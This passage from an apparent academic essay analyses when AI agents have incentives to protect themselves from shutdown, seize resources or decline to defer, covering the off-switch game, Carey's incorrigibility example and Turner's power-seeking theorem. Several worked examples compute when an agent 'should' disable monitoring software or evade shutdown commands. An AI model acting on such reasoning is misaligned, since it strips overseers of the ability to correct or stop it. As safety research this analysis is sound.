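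Greater danger gives an agent two reasons to spend more on protecting itself. First, there is more risk for protection to remove, which is why 1 − p0 appears in the threshold. Second, an agent that will probably be stopped gives up little by using resources now, because it probably wouldn't have had the chance to use them later. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call the second of these the "dead-anyway" effect. They calculate the most a person would pay for a given reduction in his chance of dying, assuming that he values money more alive than dead and can't insure against being at high risk. In one of their examples, a person with a wealth of 50 would pay 15.7 to cut the risk from 25 per cent to 18.75 per cent. They add that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure.

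Pratt and Zeckhauser also mention a puzzle about Russian roulette. People tend to think that removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun is worth more than removing one of four, though both lower the chance of death by 1/6. They say that a rational person should pay more when there are four bullets, since he will still have an even chance of dying, and his money will then be worth less to him. The budget model shows why, if we assume that nobody would do the agent's work without it. Removing one of four bullets raises the agent's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2, so it could give up a third of its resources and be no worse off (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). Removing the only bullet raises its chance from 5/6 to 1, so it could give up only a sixth before being worse off.

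If an agent has no chance of surviving without protection (p0 = 0), the threshold is 0, so even very weak protection is worth trying. With k at only 0.5 and no replacement, this agent should spend about 47 per cent of its budget to get a 21 per cent chance of survival. An agent with the same k but a p0 of 0.9 should spend nothing.

Pratt and Zeckhauser describe an opposing "high-payment" effect. A person who has already paid a lot is poorer, so each further dollar matters more to him and he becomes less willing to spend it. The budget model lacks this effect, again because every unit of output counts equally.

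The dead-anyway effect also depends on what happens to the resources an agent leaves behind. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, show that it can reverse for a person who cares about his heirs. Much of his wealth may be earning power, which disappears when he dies. If he can't buy life insurance, an extra dollar may do more for his heirs after his death than for him if he lived. In that case, greater danger makes him less willing to pay for safety. The evidence about real people is unclear. Breyer and Felder cite a questionnaire study in which most people offered more when the starting risk was smaller. They also cite a panel study in which risk measures such as age and recent hospital stays had no significant effect on how much people valued extra wealth.

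An AI system may well leave usable resources to a successor, and if its p0 is low, this greatly affects how much it should spend on protecting itself. Suppose that p0 is 0.1 and w is 0.8. In the original model, the agent's threshold is about 0.56, so it should spend something on almost any protection that works. If a successor inherits whatever the agent has not spent and turns each unit into 0.8 units of output, the threshold rises to about 4.6, because spending on protection now reduces output whether or not the agent survives. For an agent with a p0 of 0.9, the same change only raises the threshold from 45 to 49.

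### Why greater capability can raise or lower spending

In the model, whether a more capable system should spend more on protecting itself depends on what it has become better at. If it gets better at finding weaknesses in its off-switch or at persuading its operators, k rises. If it becomes twice as productive and its replacement doesn't, w, the replacement's output relative to the system's own, halves. The agent with a p0 of 0.9, a w of 0.8 and a k of 20 should spend nothing. If its k rises to 60 and its w drops to 0.5, the threshold for k falls from 45 to 18, and the agent should spend about 1.8 per cent of its budget on protection.

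But people rarely switch off a system that works well, so capability may also make the agent safer without any effort by the agent. If p0 rises to 0.99 while k is 60 and w is 0.5, the threshold is 198 and the agent should again spend nothing. A capable system may also finish the job sooner, leave its work in a form that others can use, or train a successor that shares its goal. All of these raise w, and an agent that raises w far enough has no reason to spend resources on protection, even if protection would take very few.

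A more capable agent also has more ways to protect itself, and the best one may be harmless. *The Veto Variable* argues that a settled goal gives an agent a reason to weaken people's power to override it, but treats the choice of method as depending on the resources each one requires. The agent might remove the people who hold that power, influence them, make itself indispensable to them, or comply with their wishes. If good work and obedience make shutdown unlikely, they may require fewer resources than any other form of protection.

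People may be less willing to shut down an agent if nobody else can do its work. But if the agent makes itself indispensable, w is low, so an agent that cares only about its goal loses more if it stops for another reason, such as an accident. Training a good successor makes the agent more likely to be replaced, but it loses much less if that happens. The budget model treats p0 and w as separate numbers, although in practice one action will often change both.

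### When taking resources pays for itself

The budget model also fixes the agent's resources at one unit. An agent that can acquire more may face a weaker trade-off between protecting itself and pursuing its goal, or none at all. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when an agent has reason to acquire more resources.

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can include energy, matter or a technology that makes further actions possible. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total.

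The main results concern a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources but never uses them up, and produces new ones at some point. It is a "free lunch" if it needs no resources to begin with. They give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later pay it back. (Their formal definition is stricter, since no single step may use up what the agent puts in, so the panels qualify only if one step is long enough to cover both making them and recovering the energy.)

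If one of the agent's best plans leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in the region, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from there. This result is weak because the extra resources might be useless, in which case the agent loses nothing by taking them but gains nothing either. A stronger theorem covers resources that the agent can use. If they allow a better plan elsewhere than any the agent could carry out there without them, every best plan takes resources from the region. This also holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

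The Bit Universe, a toy example in the paper, illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or permanently disordered. Burning an ordered bit gives the agent one unit of energy and leaves the bit disordered, while flipping a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to some regions than to others. Suppose it gives one region no weight, and the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits. Every optimal plan then burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the unweighted region to power changes elsewhere. Giving the region some weight doesn't preserve its original state, since the agent will then turn its bits to 1s or burn them, leaving at most one 0.

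Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful AI system wouldn't leave humanity alone just because there are plenty of resources in space. The system would still have reason to take Earth's smaller supply if collecting it yielded a surplus. To show that the system would leave Earth alone, one would have to argue that collecting Earth's resources wouldn't yield a surplus. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and people already make a surplus from Earth's resources.

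This argument makes the right comparison but leaves one side of it largely unexamined. The figure for sunlight measures how much energy is there, not how much an agent would have left after collecting it against opposition. Humans also produce their surplus without anyone trying to stop them as a species.

Their model also makes acquisition easy in other ways. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by taking a long time, unlike Gallow's agent with the milk. The agent in the model always finds the best plan, however complicated it is, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system with limited computing power might never find it. They also say that the model can handle other agents only to the extent that the agent can already predict the results of its actions in each region, whoever is there.

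The model offers little direct insight into survival, because it places the agent outside its own environment. Its inventors suggest that death could be represented as the loss of all effective actions once certain regions enter certain states, though they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". But if acquisition works as they describe, it can change how much an agent should spend on protection. In the budget model, an agent with a p0 of 0.9, a w of 0.8 and a k of 20 should spend nothing. If it doubles its resources to two units, and others would still produce only 0.8 without it, the threshold for k drops from 45 to 7.5. The agent should then spend about 2 per cent of its larger budget on protection, because it has much more to lose by being stopped. If the new resources would pass to a successor, the increase in spending would be smaller or might disappear.

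### Retaliation and cooperation

Both models assume that nothing the agent does to protect itself changes how other people behave. But operators who find that a system has been guarding against shutdown might well take that as a reason to shut it down. The gain from self-protection in the budget model is small enough that a slight increase in the risk of shutdown would cancel it. The agent in the top row of the table spends 3.5 per cent of its budget to raise its chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.95. If the discovery of its precautions lowered that chance by two percentage points, to 0.93, the agent would have done better to spend nothing.

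Taking resources can remain worthwhile despite much more retaliation, at least if it succeeds on the scale that Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind. If an agent has no replacement and doubles its resources, it comes out ahead as long as its chance of survival stays above 0.45, half of what it was. The prospect of a hostile response therefore gives an agent a strong reason to avoid small precautions that people would notice, but a weaker reason to avoid a large seizure of resources that would probably succeed. Operators may also respond to each precaution with a better off-switch. In that case, k falls over time, and the agent has to keep spending to maintain the same protection.

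The agent may also depend on people's help, most obviously if it runs on hardware that they maintain. In the example from the top row, losing cooperation worth 2 per cent of its output would cancel the whole gain from protection. In discussing trade, Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to cooperate as long as that brings in more than taking resources by force. They consider this expectation reasonable only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But the comparison has to include everything that cooperation would have brought in later, because an agent that ends a productive partnership by seizing resources may lose far more than it immediately gains.

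Oversight can be one of the benefits of cooperation. *The Veto Variable* assumes an agent that sees no value in being corrected, and notes that its argument changes without that assumption. An agent that expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes would lose those corrections if it put itself beyond their reach. Its survival would then be worth less to its goal than the budget model implies, because it would keep running with mistakes that nobody could correct.

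## What an agent must know and be able to do before survival affects its choices

The budget model describes an agent that knows how much danger it is in, what protection is available and how well that protection works. Many systems know none of these things. An agent will reason its way to protecting itself only if it meets five conditions:

1. It represents the threat, so its picture of the future includes the possibility that it will stop running.
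2. It has at least one available act that would change its chance of survival.
3. It can see that the act would have this effect.
4. It plans far enough ahead to count the benefit.
5. It judges the act better than its alternatives.

A survival disposition that comes from training may need much less. A system could avoid shutdown out of something like habit, without representing the threat or weighing the benefit. But the habit can keep the system running only if some action available to the system would do so.

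### How a system can fail each condition

An agent that doesn't represent a threat will take no precautions against it, even ones that use no resources. MuZero, which doesn't represent its off-switch, is a simple case. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a less obvious example, a program that uses Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards. The program estimates how much reward each act will eventually bring, assuming that it will choose the best act at every later step. If its engineers plan to rewrite it next week, that assumption is false, but the program can't account for that and so has no reason to interfere. However, if training includes shutdowns as ordinary events after which the rewards stop, the program can learn to avoid whatever leads to them, just as it would learn to avoid a hole in the floor.

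Suppose a translation program learns, from a document it is translating, that its company will retire it tonight. It can only choose the words of the translation, and nobody will read them before tomorrow. Like the condemned prisoner, it may have a large stake in survival but no way to protect itself, so survival gives it no reason to translate the document differently.

A system may be able to protect itself without knowing that it can. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot will sell it unless it starts cleaning under the sofa, and the robot doesn't know this. It may still clean there because it has detected dust, and so survive by luck. An observer who knew of the owner's plan could easily mistake the cleaning for self-preservation.

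An agent with a short time horizon may also have no reason to protect itself. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, considers an AI system that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world might help in principle, but not if it takes longer than five minutes. Similarly, an agent has a reason to avoid a shutdown only if it cares about something that happens afterward. A robot that cares only about today's deliveries loses nothing if its owner switches it off at midnight. But if someone is about to stop a ten-minute task halfway through, and the agent can prevent this in a second, it has a reason to do so even if it cares about nothing beyond those ten minutes.

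Finally, an agent may understand all of this and still decide not to protect itself, because doing so would use too many resources or because it prefers to obey the people in charge.

### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

Carlsmith's framework concerns AI systems that seek power in ways their developers did not intend. His main example is world takeover, but he says the framework generally applies to milder behaviour too, including interference with shutdown. He divides the conditions into three groups: agency, motivation and incentives.

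The agency conditions require a system that can search for plans, choose among them and carry them out. Its behaviour in the given case must also result from such planning. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan for avoiding shutdown even though its actual output doesn't come from planning. The system's search must include the relevant plan for survival, and the system must be coherent enough to finish what it starts, since abandoning a backup halfway would leave it unprotected.

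An agent may fail to consider a plan because it would reject the plan anyway, or only because the plan has never occurred to it. Someone asked to fetch coffee doesn't consider world conquest, and would reject the idea if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this with a person without a conscience who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour, although the robbery would be well worth it by his own standards. An AI system that leaves its off-switch alone only because it hasn't thought of disabling it is not very safe, since a stray remark in an email could give it the idea.

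The motivation conditions are that the system cares at least partly about causing results in the world, and that it cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that companies will probably build systems that meet or nearly meet the agency and motivation conditions, because they want ones that can run long projects. He is less sure that these systems will care about results that far ahead, since many useful tasks are short.

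His incentive condition requires the system's best power-seeking option to be better overall, from the system's point of view, than its best alternative. This depends on how satisfied the system would be with the alternative, how likely it is to succeed, how much it values success and dislikes failure, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. For example, an employee thinking of stealing $10 million from her company has to consider whether she likes her present life, whether she minds lying, and what happens if the police catch her.

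Failure matters because a failed attempt can leave an agent worse off than not trying. Suppose an AI system expects a utility of 8 if it leaves its monitoring software alone. If it disables the software without being caught, the result is worth 11, which is 12 minus 1 for a deception it would rather avoid. If its operators catch it, the result is worth 2. With an even chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.5, so the system should leave the software alone. With a 90 per cent chance, the attempt is worth 10.1, so the system should go ahead. The two options are equal when the chance of success is two in three.

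Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover avoids these complications by imagining a system so powerful that it can take over easily and in many ways. Such a system need not worry about failure, and if it dislikes one method it can choose another. Escaping shutdown may require much less power, since a system might only need to change one line in a script. But the system would also gain much less than it would from a takeover, so a moderate dislike of deception or a moderate risk of discovery could deter it.

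### The link between a decision and a shutdown

Whether an agent can change its odds of survival depends on its *action set*, the acts open to it in a given situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for analysing this with *causal influence diagrams*, which have one point for the agent's decision, one for its utility and others for whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to their direct effects.

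In this framework, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if its decision can change its expected utility through its effect on that thing alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the thing to the utility.

A hypothetical warehouse robot's utility is the number of boxes it packs. This afternoon it can either pack 4 boxes, or visit a control panel and pack 1. If the power stays on overnight, it will pack 10 more. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the decision to the boxes packed this afternoon, another from those boxes to the utility, and a third from the overnight power to the utility. If the panel controls only the lights, the power stays on with probability 0.5 whatever the robot does, so no arrow runs from the decision to the power. If the panel can also delay a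 power cut, an arrow does run from the decision to the power, which completes a path from the decision through the power to the utility.

| What the panel does | Boxes expected from packing | Boxes expected from visiting the panel | Difference due to the power alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only the lights | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 | Pack |
| Raises the chance of power to 0.7 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 2 | Pack |
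| Raises the chance of power to 0.9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 | Visit the panel |

In the top row, the robot would benefit from control over the power, because if it could keep the power on, it would expect 14 boxes instead of 9. Everitt and colleagues call this benefit *value of control*, and it does not depend on whether the agent can exercise that control. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a forerunner of their paper, criticised earlier definitions of incentives for including events that an agent can't feasibly bring about.

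The middle row shows that a control incentive doesn't always affect behaviour. Visiting the panel would gain the robot 2 boxes through its effect on the power but lose it 3 in the afternoon, so the robot keeps packing. The gain of 2 is the rise in survival probability multiplied by the stake (0.2 × 10), which is the left-hand side of the earlier rule for when protection is worthwhile. To predict what the agent will do, we also need to know what it would give up. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't show the relative strength of incentives. A path in a diagram also doesn't guarantee an incentive. If the warehouse had only 4 boxes left, and the robot could pack them all by evening, the power would make no difference.

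Designers can remove the incentive by disconnecting the panel, so that the robot's actions no longer affect its power, or by counting only the boxes it packs before evening, so that staying powered afterward doesn't increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest the second kind of change for a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Such a system may benefit from making its users' opinions more extreme, because their clicks then become easier to predict. If designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, changing people's opinions no longer helps it.

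Carlsmith calls these two approaches *option control* and *motivation control*. He expects safety will usually depend on both, much as societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

An AI system may have several ways to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that developers have trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation to influence whether the user asks it to shut down. If the user does ask, it could open a new chat window and carry on. Carey and Everitt therefore distinguish the request, the system's decision to obey and the shutdown itself. A system may decide to obey and still fail to shut down, for example if it earlier created other programs that continue its work and don't take orders. But a person who can pull the plug doesn't need the system to obey. Designers who block only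 one way of avoiding shutdown may leave others open.

### New tools with the same goals

A preference for survival doesn't affect an agent's choices if none of its available actions changes its chance of survival. Suppose a second warehouse robot assigns a utility of 6 to its own survival, in addition to valuing the boxes. While the panel controls only the lights, this adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the value of each option. Packing is then worth 12 and visiting the panel 9, so the second robot packs like the first, and an observer couldn't tell from their behavior which one values survival.

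Then an electrician connects the panel to the power, so visiting it now raises the chance of survival to 0.7. The first robot still packs. For the second robot, packing is worth 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 12 and visiting the panel is worth 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 12.2, so it goes to the panel. Neither robot's goals have changed. The second robot already valued survival, but that added the same amount to the worth of each option until one of them changed its chance of surviving.

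The same thing can happen when people give an AI system more tools or permissions for ordinary reasons. An agent allowed to restart crashed programs may be able to restart itself. Access to staff email may let it contact the people deciding whether to replace it. A system's good behaviour before it had such tools is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with them. Everitt and colleagues note that causal diagrams deal poorly with relationships that change over time, so analysts would also need to redraw the diagram whenever a system gains a relevant permission.

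The exception is an agent with a false belief, such as the one that deletes a file because it thinks this will stop a shutdown. Its preference affects what it does but not whether it survives.

Chin discusses both limiting an agent's actions and using shutdown mechanisms that work whether or not the agent concludes that it should stop. Both measures are useful even if nobody knows what the agent wants, but developers have to find every way it could affect its shutdown.

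### The off-switch game

People who shut a system down may have information that it lacks, whereas the power cut that stops the warehouse robot is no evidence about whether packing boxes is a good idea. *The Off-Switch Game* examines a robot that aims to benefit a particular human but is unsure what would benefit her. This robot can act at once and bypass its off-switch, switch itself off, or propose the act and let her decide whether to press the switch.

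Suppose a robot can be switched off by its user, and it thinks an act would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, she will allow the act when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot should therefore leave the off switch working. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once because she prevents the act when it would harm her.

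The paper proves that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the act is good, though it then gains less by deferring.

The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about whether the act is good. If she tossed a coin, deferring would be worth only 1, half the value of acting at once, so the robot should act. The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that the act is good, it can learn nothing from her decision, and any chance that she will wrongly press the switch is a reason to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that deferring is never the best option if the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty.

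More realistically, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e is greater than 0.4. The reason lies in what the robot should believe after she presses the switch. If e is 0.1, a press lowers the probability that the act is good from 0.6 to about 0.14. Going ahead would then be worth about −7.1, so the robot's stake in continuing is negative and it is better off stopping. If e is 0.4, the act is equally likely to be good or bad after a press, and going ahead is worth the same as stopping. If e is greater than 0.4, the robot would rather go ahead even after she has pressed the switch.

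Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of whether the car is doing that. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

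An agent may also defer for reasons other than uncertainty about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its agent learns from rewards when to ask for oversight and when to act alone. For either kind of agent, deferring has to serve its own objective. An agent whose only objective is paperclips gains nothing from learning what would benefit a human, unless it also learns something about paperclips.

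### A shutdown request as a warning

Thorstad uses similar reasoning to challenge the claim that it is hard to build AI systems that people can shut down before the systems cause a catastrophe. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that prefers either to keep running or to stop, but Thorstad points out that a request to shut down can change this preference. People who urgently ask a system to stop may have seen a danger that it has missed, so the request should raise its estimate of the chance that continuing would be disastrous. If the possible disaster is bad enough, even a small increase can make shutdown the better option.

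A shutdown request is weaker evidence of danger the more often people make such requests for other reasons. Suppose that continuing is usually worth 10 to an agent, stopping is worth 0, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that continuing will cause a catastrophe worth −1,000. Before the agent learns whether anyone has requested shutdown, continuing is worth about 9. If people would request shutdown in 90 per cent of catastrophic cases but only 2 per cent of others, a request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 4.3 per cent. Continuing is then worth about −34, so the agent should stop.

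But if people would also make the request in half of all harmless cases, perhaps to save money or install an upgrade, a request raises the probability of catastrophe only to about 0.18 per cent. Continuing is still worth about 8, so the danger alone gives the agent no reason to comply. Thorstad suggests letting people say how concerned they are, which would help an agent tell an emergency from routine maintenance.

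The argument also requires an agent that cares about the harm. For an agent that doesn't, a request is mainly evidence that somebody is about to press the button. This could even encourage the agent to resist, because it may not have known about the threat before. Thorstad accepts that his argument would fail for such agents, and for agents that are badly confused about human preferences. But as in his reply to Thornley, he says that people who expect such agents have to defend that assumption.

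### Why an agent may still refuse to defer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an agent may decide not to defer to humans even if it wants to satisfy their preferences and is unsure what they are. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice always reveals her true preference, asking raises the expected utility to 40.5, because she will prevent the few bad bookings.

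The gain from asking is so small that a small error rate cancels it. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book the hotel without asking. She might mishear the question, deceive herself about what she wants or lie for strategic reasons. In the example with +10 and −10, asking was worthwhile at error rates of up to 40 per cent, because the robot was much less sure that the act was good. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, there is a case in which an agent is confident enough not to ask.

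He also distinguishes deferring from learning. When Rob defers, he has to do what Alice tells him. If he could hear her answer and then decide for himself, asking could never leave him worse off under standard assumptions. But if 2 per cent of her answers are misleading, he would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can therefore value information from people without giving them any control. *The Veto Variable* points out a related possibility, which the inventors of the off-switch game also raised. If an agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off-switch, learn what it needs and then decide what to do.

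Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably decline to defer if his initial beliefs about Alice's preferences are reasonable, since she is probably mistaken when she rejects a good hotel. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people when they fail to specify their preferences correctly, and specifying an agent's initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the agent may confidently override someone who is right.

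Neth also questions whether AI agents will always want more information. The standard proof that free information can't make an agent worse off assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent may avoid information that could mislead it if it gives special weight to the worst outcomes or realises that its own reasoning could malfunction.

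An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human makes no errors. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human is perfectly rational but lacks some of the AI system's information, and the system sometimes does best to avoid shutdown. Allowing them to communicate more never lowers the payoff they can expect, but limited communication can make the system defer to the human less often. Better communication therefore may not always make a system easier to control.

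### When the agent's values are wrong

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a human's preferences by observing her behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programming error prevents the agent from interpreting those preferences correctly.

In his example, an AI system can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and can advise the system. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the system's reward function has the wrong sign in one place, so that it sees the risky option as worth either 2 or 54. A faulty system always takes the risky option, because both numbers are greater than 1. It is uncertain about the option's value, as the off-switch game requires, but nothing the human says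 can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other case can bring in more than 2, the human does worse on average than if the system had never run. An off-switch doesn't help her if the system decides for itself whether to obey it.

Carey then considers a system that engineers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can tell it to take the safe option and then order a shutdown if it takes the risk instead. This gives her 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. People are most likely to need an off-switch when something else has gone wrong, so he argues that designers should look for shutdown methods like this one, which depend on one small, verified component and not on the system's beliefs and values all being correct.

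But hard-coding fails if the system can avoid the situation in which it has to obey. In another version of the example, the faulty system takes a route that never brings it within reach of the shutdown command. Designers might try to prevent this by rewarding the system for shutting down exactly as much as it expects to gain by continuing. The system will then accept shutdown if avoiding the command would use even a small amount of resources, but it will still avoid the command if it can gain a little by doing so, perhaps by using the button's hardware for something else.

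## Whether most possible goals favour survival

The agents in the previous section mostly have goals that somebody could write down, but people may not know the goal of a future AI system. According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so people can't infer a system's goal from its intelligence. Some researchers therefore ask what share of all possible goals would give an agent a reason to survive. If the share is large, an agent with an unknown goal probably has such a reason, provided that its goal is something like a random draw from the possibilities.

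### A simple count

Suppose shutdown leads to one end state, and an agent that keeps running can choose freely among n others. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goal, we draw the value of each state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + 1 states is then equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best for 1 in n + 1 goals. Half of all goals favour survival if there is one alternative to shutdown, and 90 per cent do if there are nine.

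This result depends on the agent being able to choose which state it ends up in. If it would instead end up in one of the nine states at random, the value of continuing to run would be the average of the nine values. When the distribution is symmetric, that average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it, so only half of all goals favour survival. Having more possible futures doesn't make survival more likely to be the better choice unless the agent can influence which one happens.

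The share of goals that favour survival also does not measure the size of the stake. Suppose each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of nine states then averages 0.9 and shutdown averages 0.5, so the average stake is 0.4. If all the values instead lie between 0.500 and 0.501, 90 per cent of goals still favour survival, but survival adds at most 0.001 in value. The share itself falls when protection uses resources. On the original scale, 80 per cent of goals would favour avoiding a certain shutdown if the agent had to give up 0.1 in value to do so, and 40 per cent would if it had to give up 0.5.

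### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. Thorstad (2026) sets out a simplified version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* before criticising it. The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy fixes what the agent does in each state, which determines how often it visits each one. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards from these visits, with later rewards counting for less.

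The theorem compares two acts, each of which is the agent's only way into a separate region of states. The first region contains a copy of the second if, after we swap the labels of some states, every pattern of visits available in the second is also available in the first. If it does, at least as many rearrangements of the agent's rewards favour the first act as favour the second, whatever we believe about those rewards.

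These rearrangements replace the random draw in the simple count. If an agent can either shut down or stay permanently in one of three rooms, and the rewards for these four states are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, so the other 18 favour survival. The count would still be 18 if the rewards were 3, 2.99, 2.98 and 2.97, although survival would then add at most 0.03 to the agent's reward. The theorem counts goals in this way and doesn't measure how much survival adds under each one.

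Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent discounts future rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts for only γ^k of its full size, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose that an agent that keeps running must first spend one step in a corridor, after which it can choose one of nine rooms and stay there. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next step, so it compares the corridor with shutdown, and half of all goals favour each. If the values that goals assign to the corridor, the rooms and shutdown are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour survival rises to 70 per cent when γ is 0.5 and 86 per cent when γ is 0.9, and it approaches 90 per cent as γ approaches 1.

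The theorem holds for any γ in this range, but it doesn't cover the corridor example. Shutdown puts the agent in the same state at every step, and no path through the corridor does that, so the options available by staying on don't include an exact copy of shutdown. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues use a version without discounting when they apply their results to shutdown. In that version only the long-run average reward counts, so a single step in a corridor makes no difference. The case for survival is therefore strongest for very patient agents.

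Turner and colleagues describe their result in terms of a state's power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over its possible goals and leaving out the reward for the state itself. Shutdown has very little power because the agent can't reach any other state from it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Krakovna and Kramar later extended the approach to goals that an agent might learn in training.

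### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad mainly objects to the argument that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. He complains that Turner and colleagues defend a different premise, that such systems would resist being switched off, and offer little argument for the step from resisting shutdown to taking over. An agent with more power in their sense is just better placed to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales. Tarsney makes a similar point with a group of friends ordering a pizza, who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. This objection doesn't refute the claim about survival, but it means that a reason to avoid shutdown isn't by itself a reason to take control of anything else.

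In another objection, which bears directly on survival, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem most goals favour going in. In the simple count, if there are 81 dream states and nine states outside, 90 per cent of agents would enter.

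Thorstad suggests two replies that Turner and colleagues could make. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which would give people an easy way to make AI systems harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, and as little different from shutdown. He has some sympathy with the second reply, and it seems right, since an agent that wants paperclips doesn't care how many sheep it has counted. But the same reasoning applies to the states outside Dreamland, which should count separately only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. We therefore can't use the number of states in a model to judge how many goals favour survival until we know which states those goals distinguish.

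Thorstad also objects to drawing any conclusions from rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible person who would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more possible criminals. But it wasn't by luck that he avoided becoming a criminal, and a longer list of crimes would hardly have made him more likely to become one. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's values might favour survival even though the agent could not easily have ended up with any of them.

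This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast, since the theorem doesn't model how an agent acquires its goals, but it is a weaker reason to feel reassured. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent system with imperfect training could still reliably conclude that its own shutdown would be better than disempowering humanity. Such a system would probably understand why people think so, but it might not care. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will want evidence that training would make it care.

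### Random desires about whole worlds

Gallow also starts from ignorance about the agent's goal, but he describes outcomes in much more detail. His agent has desires about complete worlds, and each world includes the choice the agent made, so two acts can never lead to the same world. For example, an agent that calculates digits of π might mind interrupting the calculation to seize resources, even if the interruption would lead to more digits in the end. Gallow draws the value of each world at random, independently of the others, from distributions that are symmetric around the same mean.

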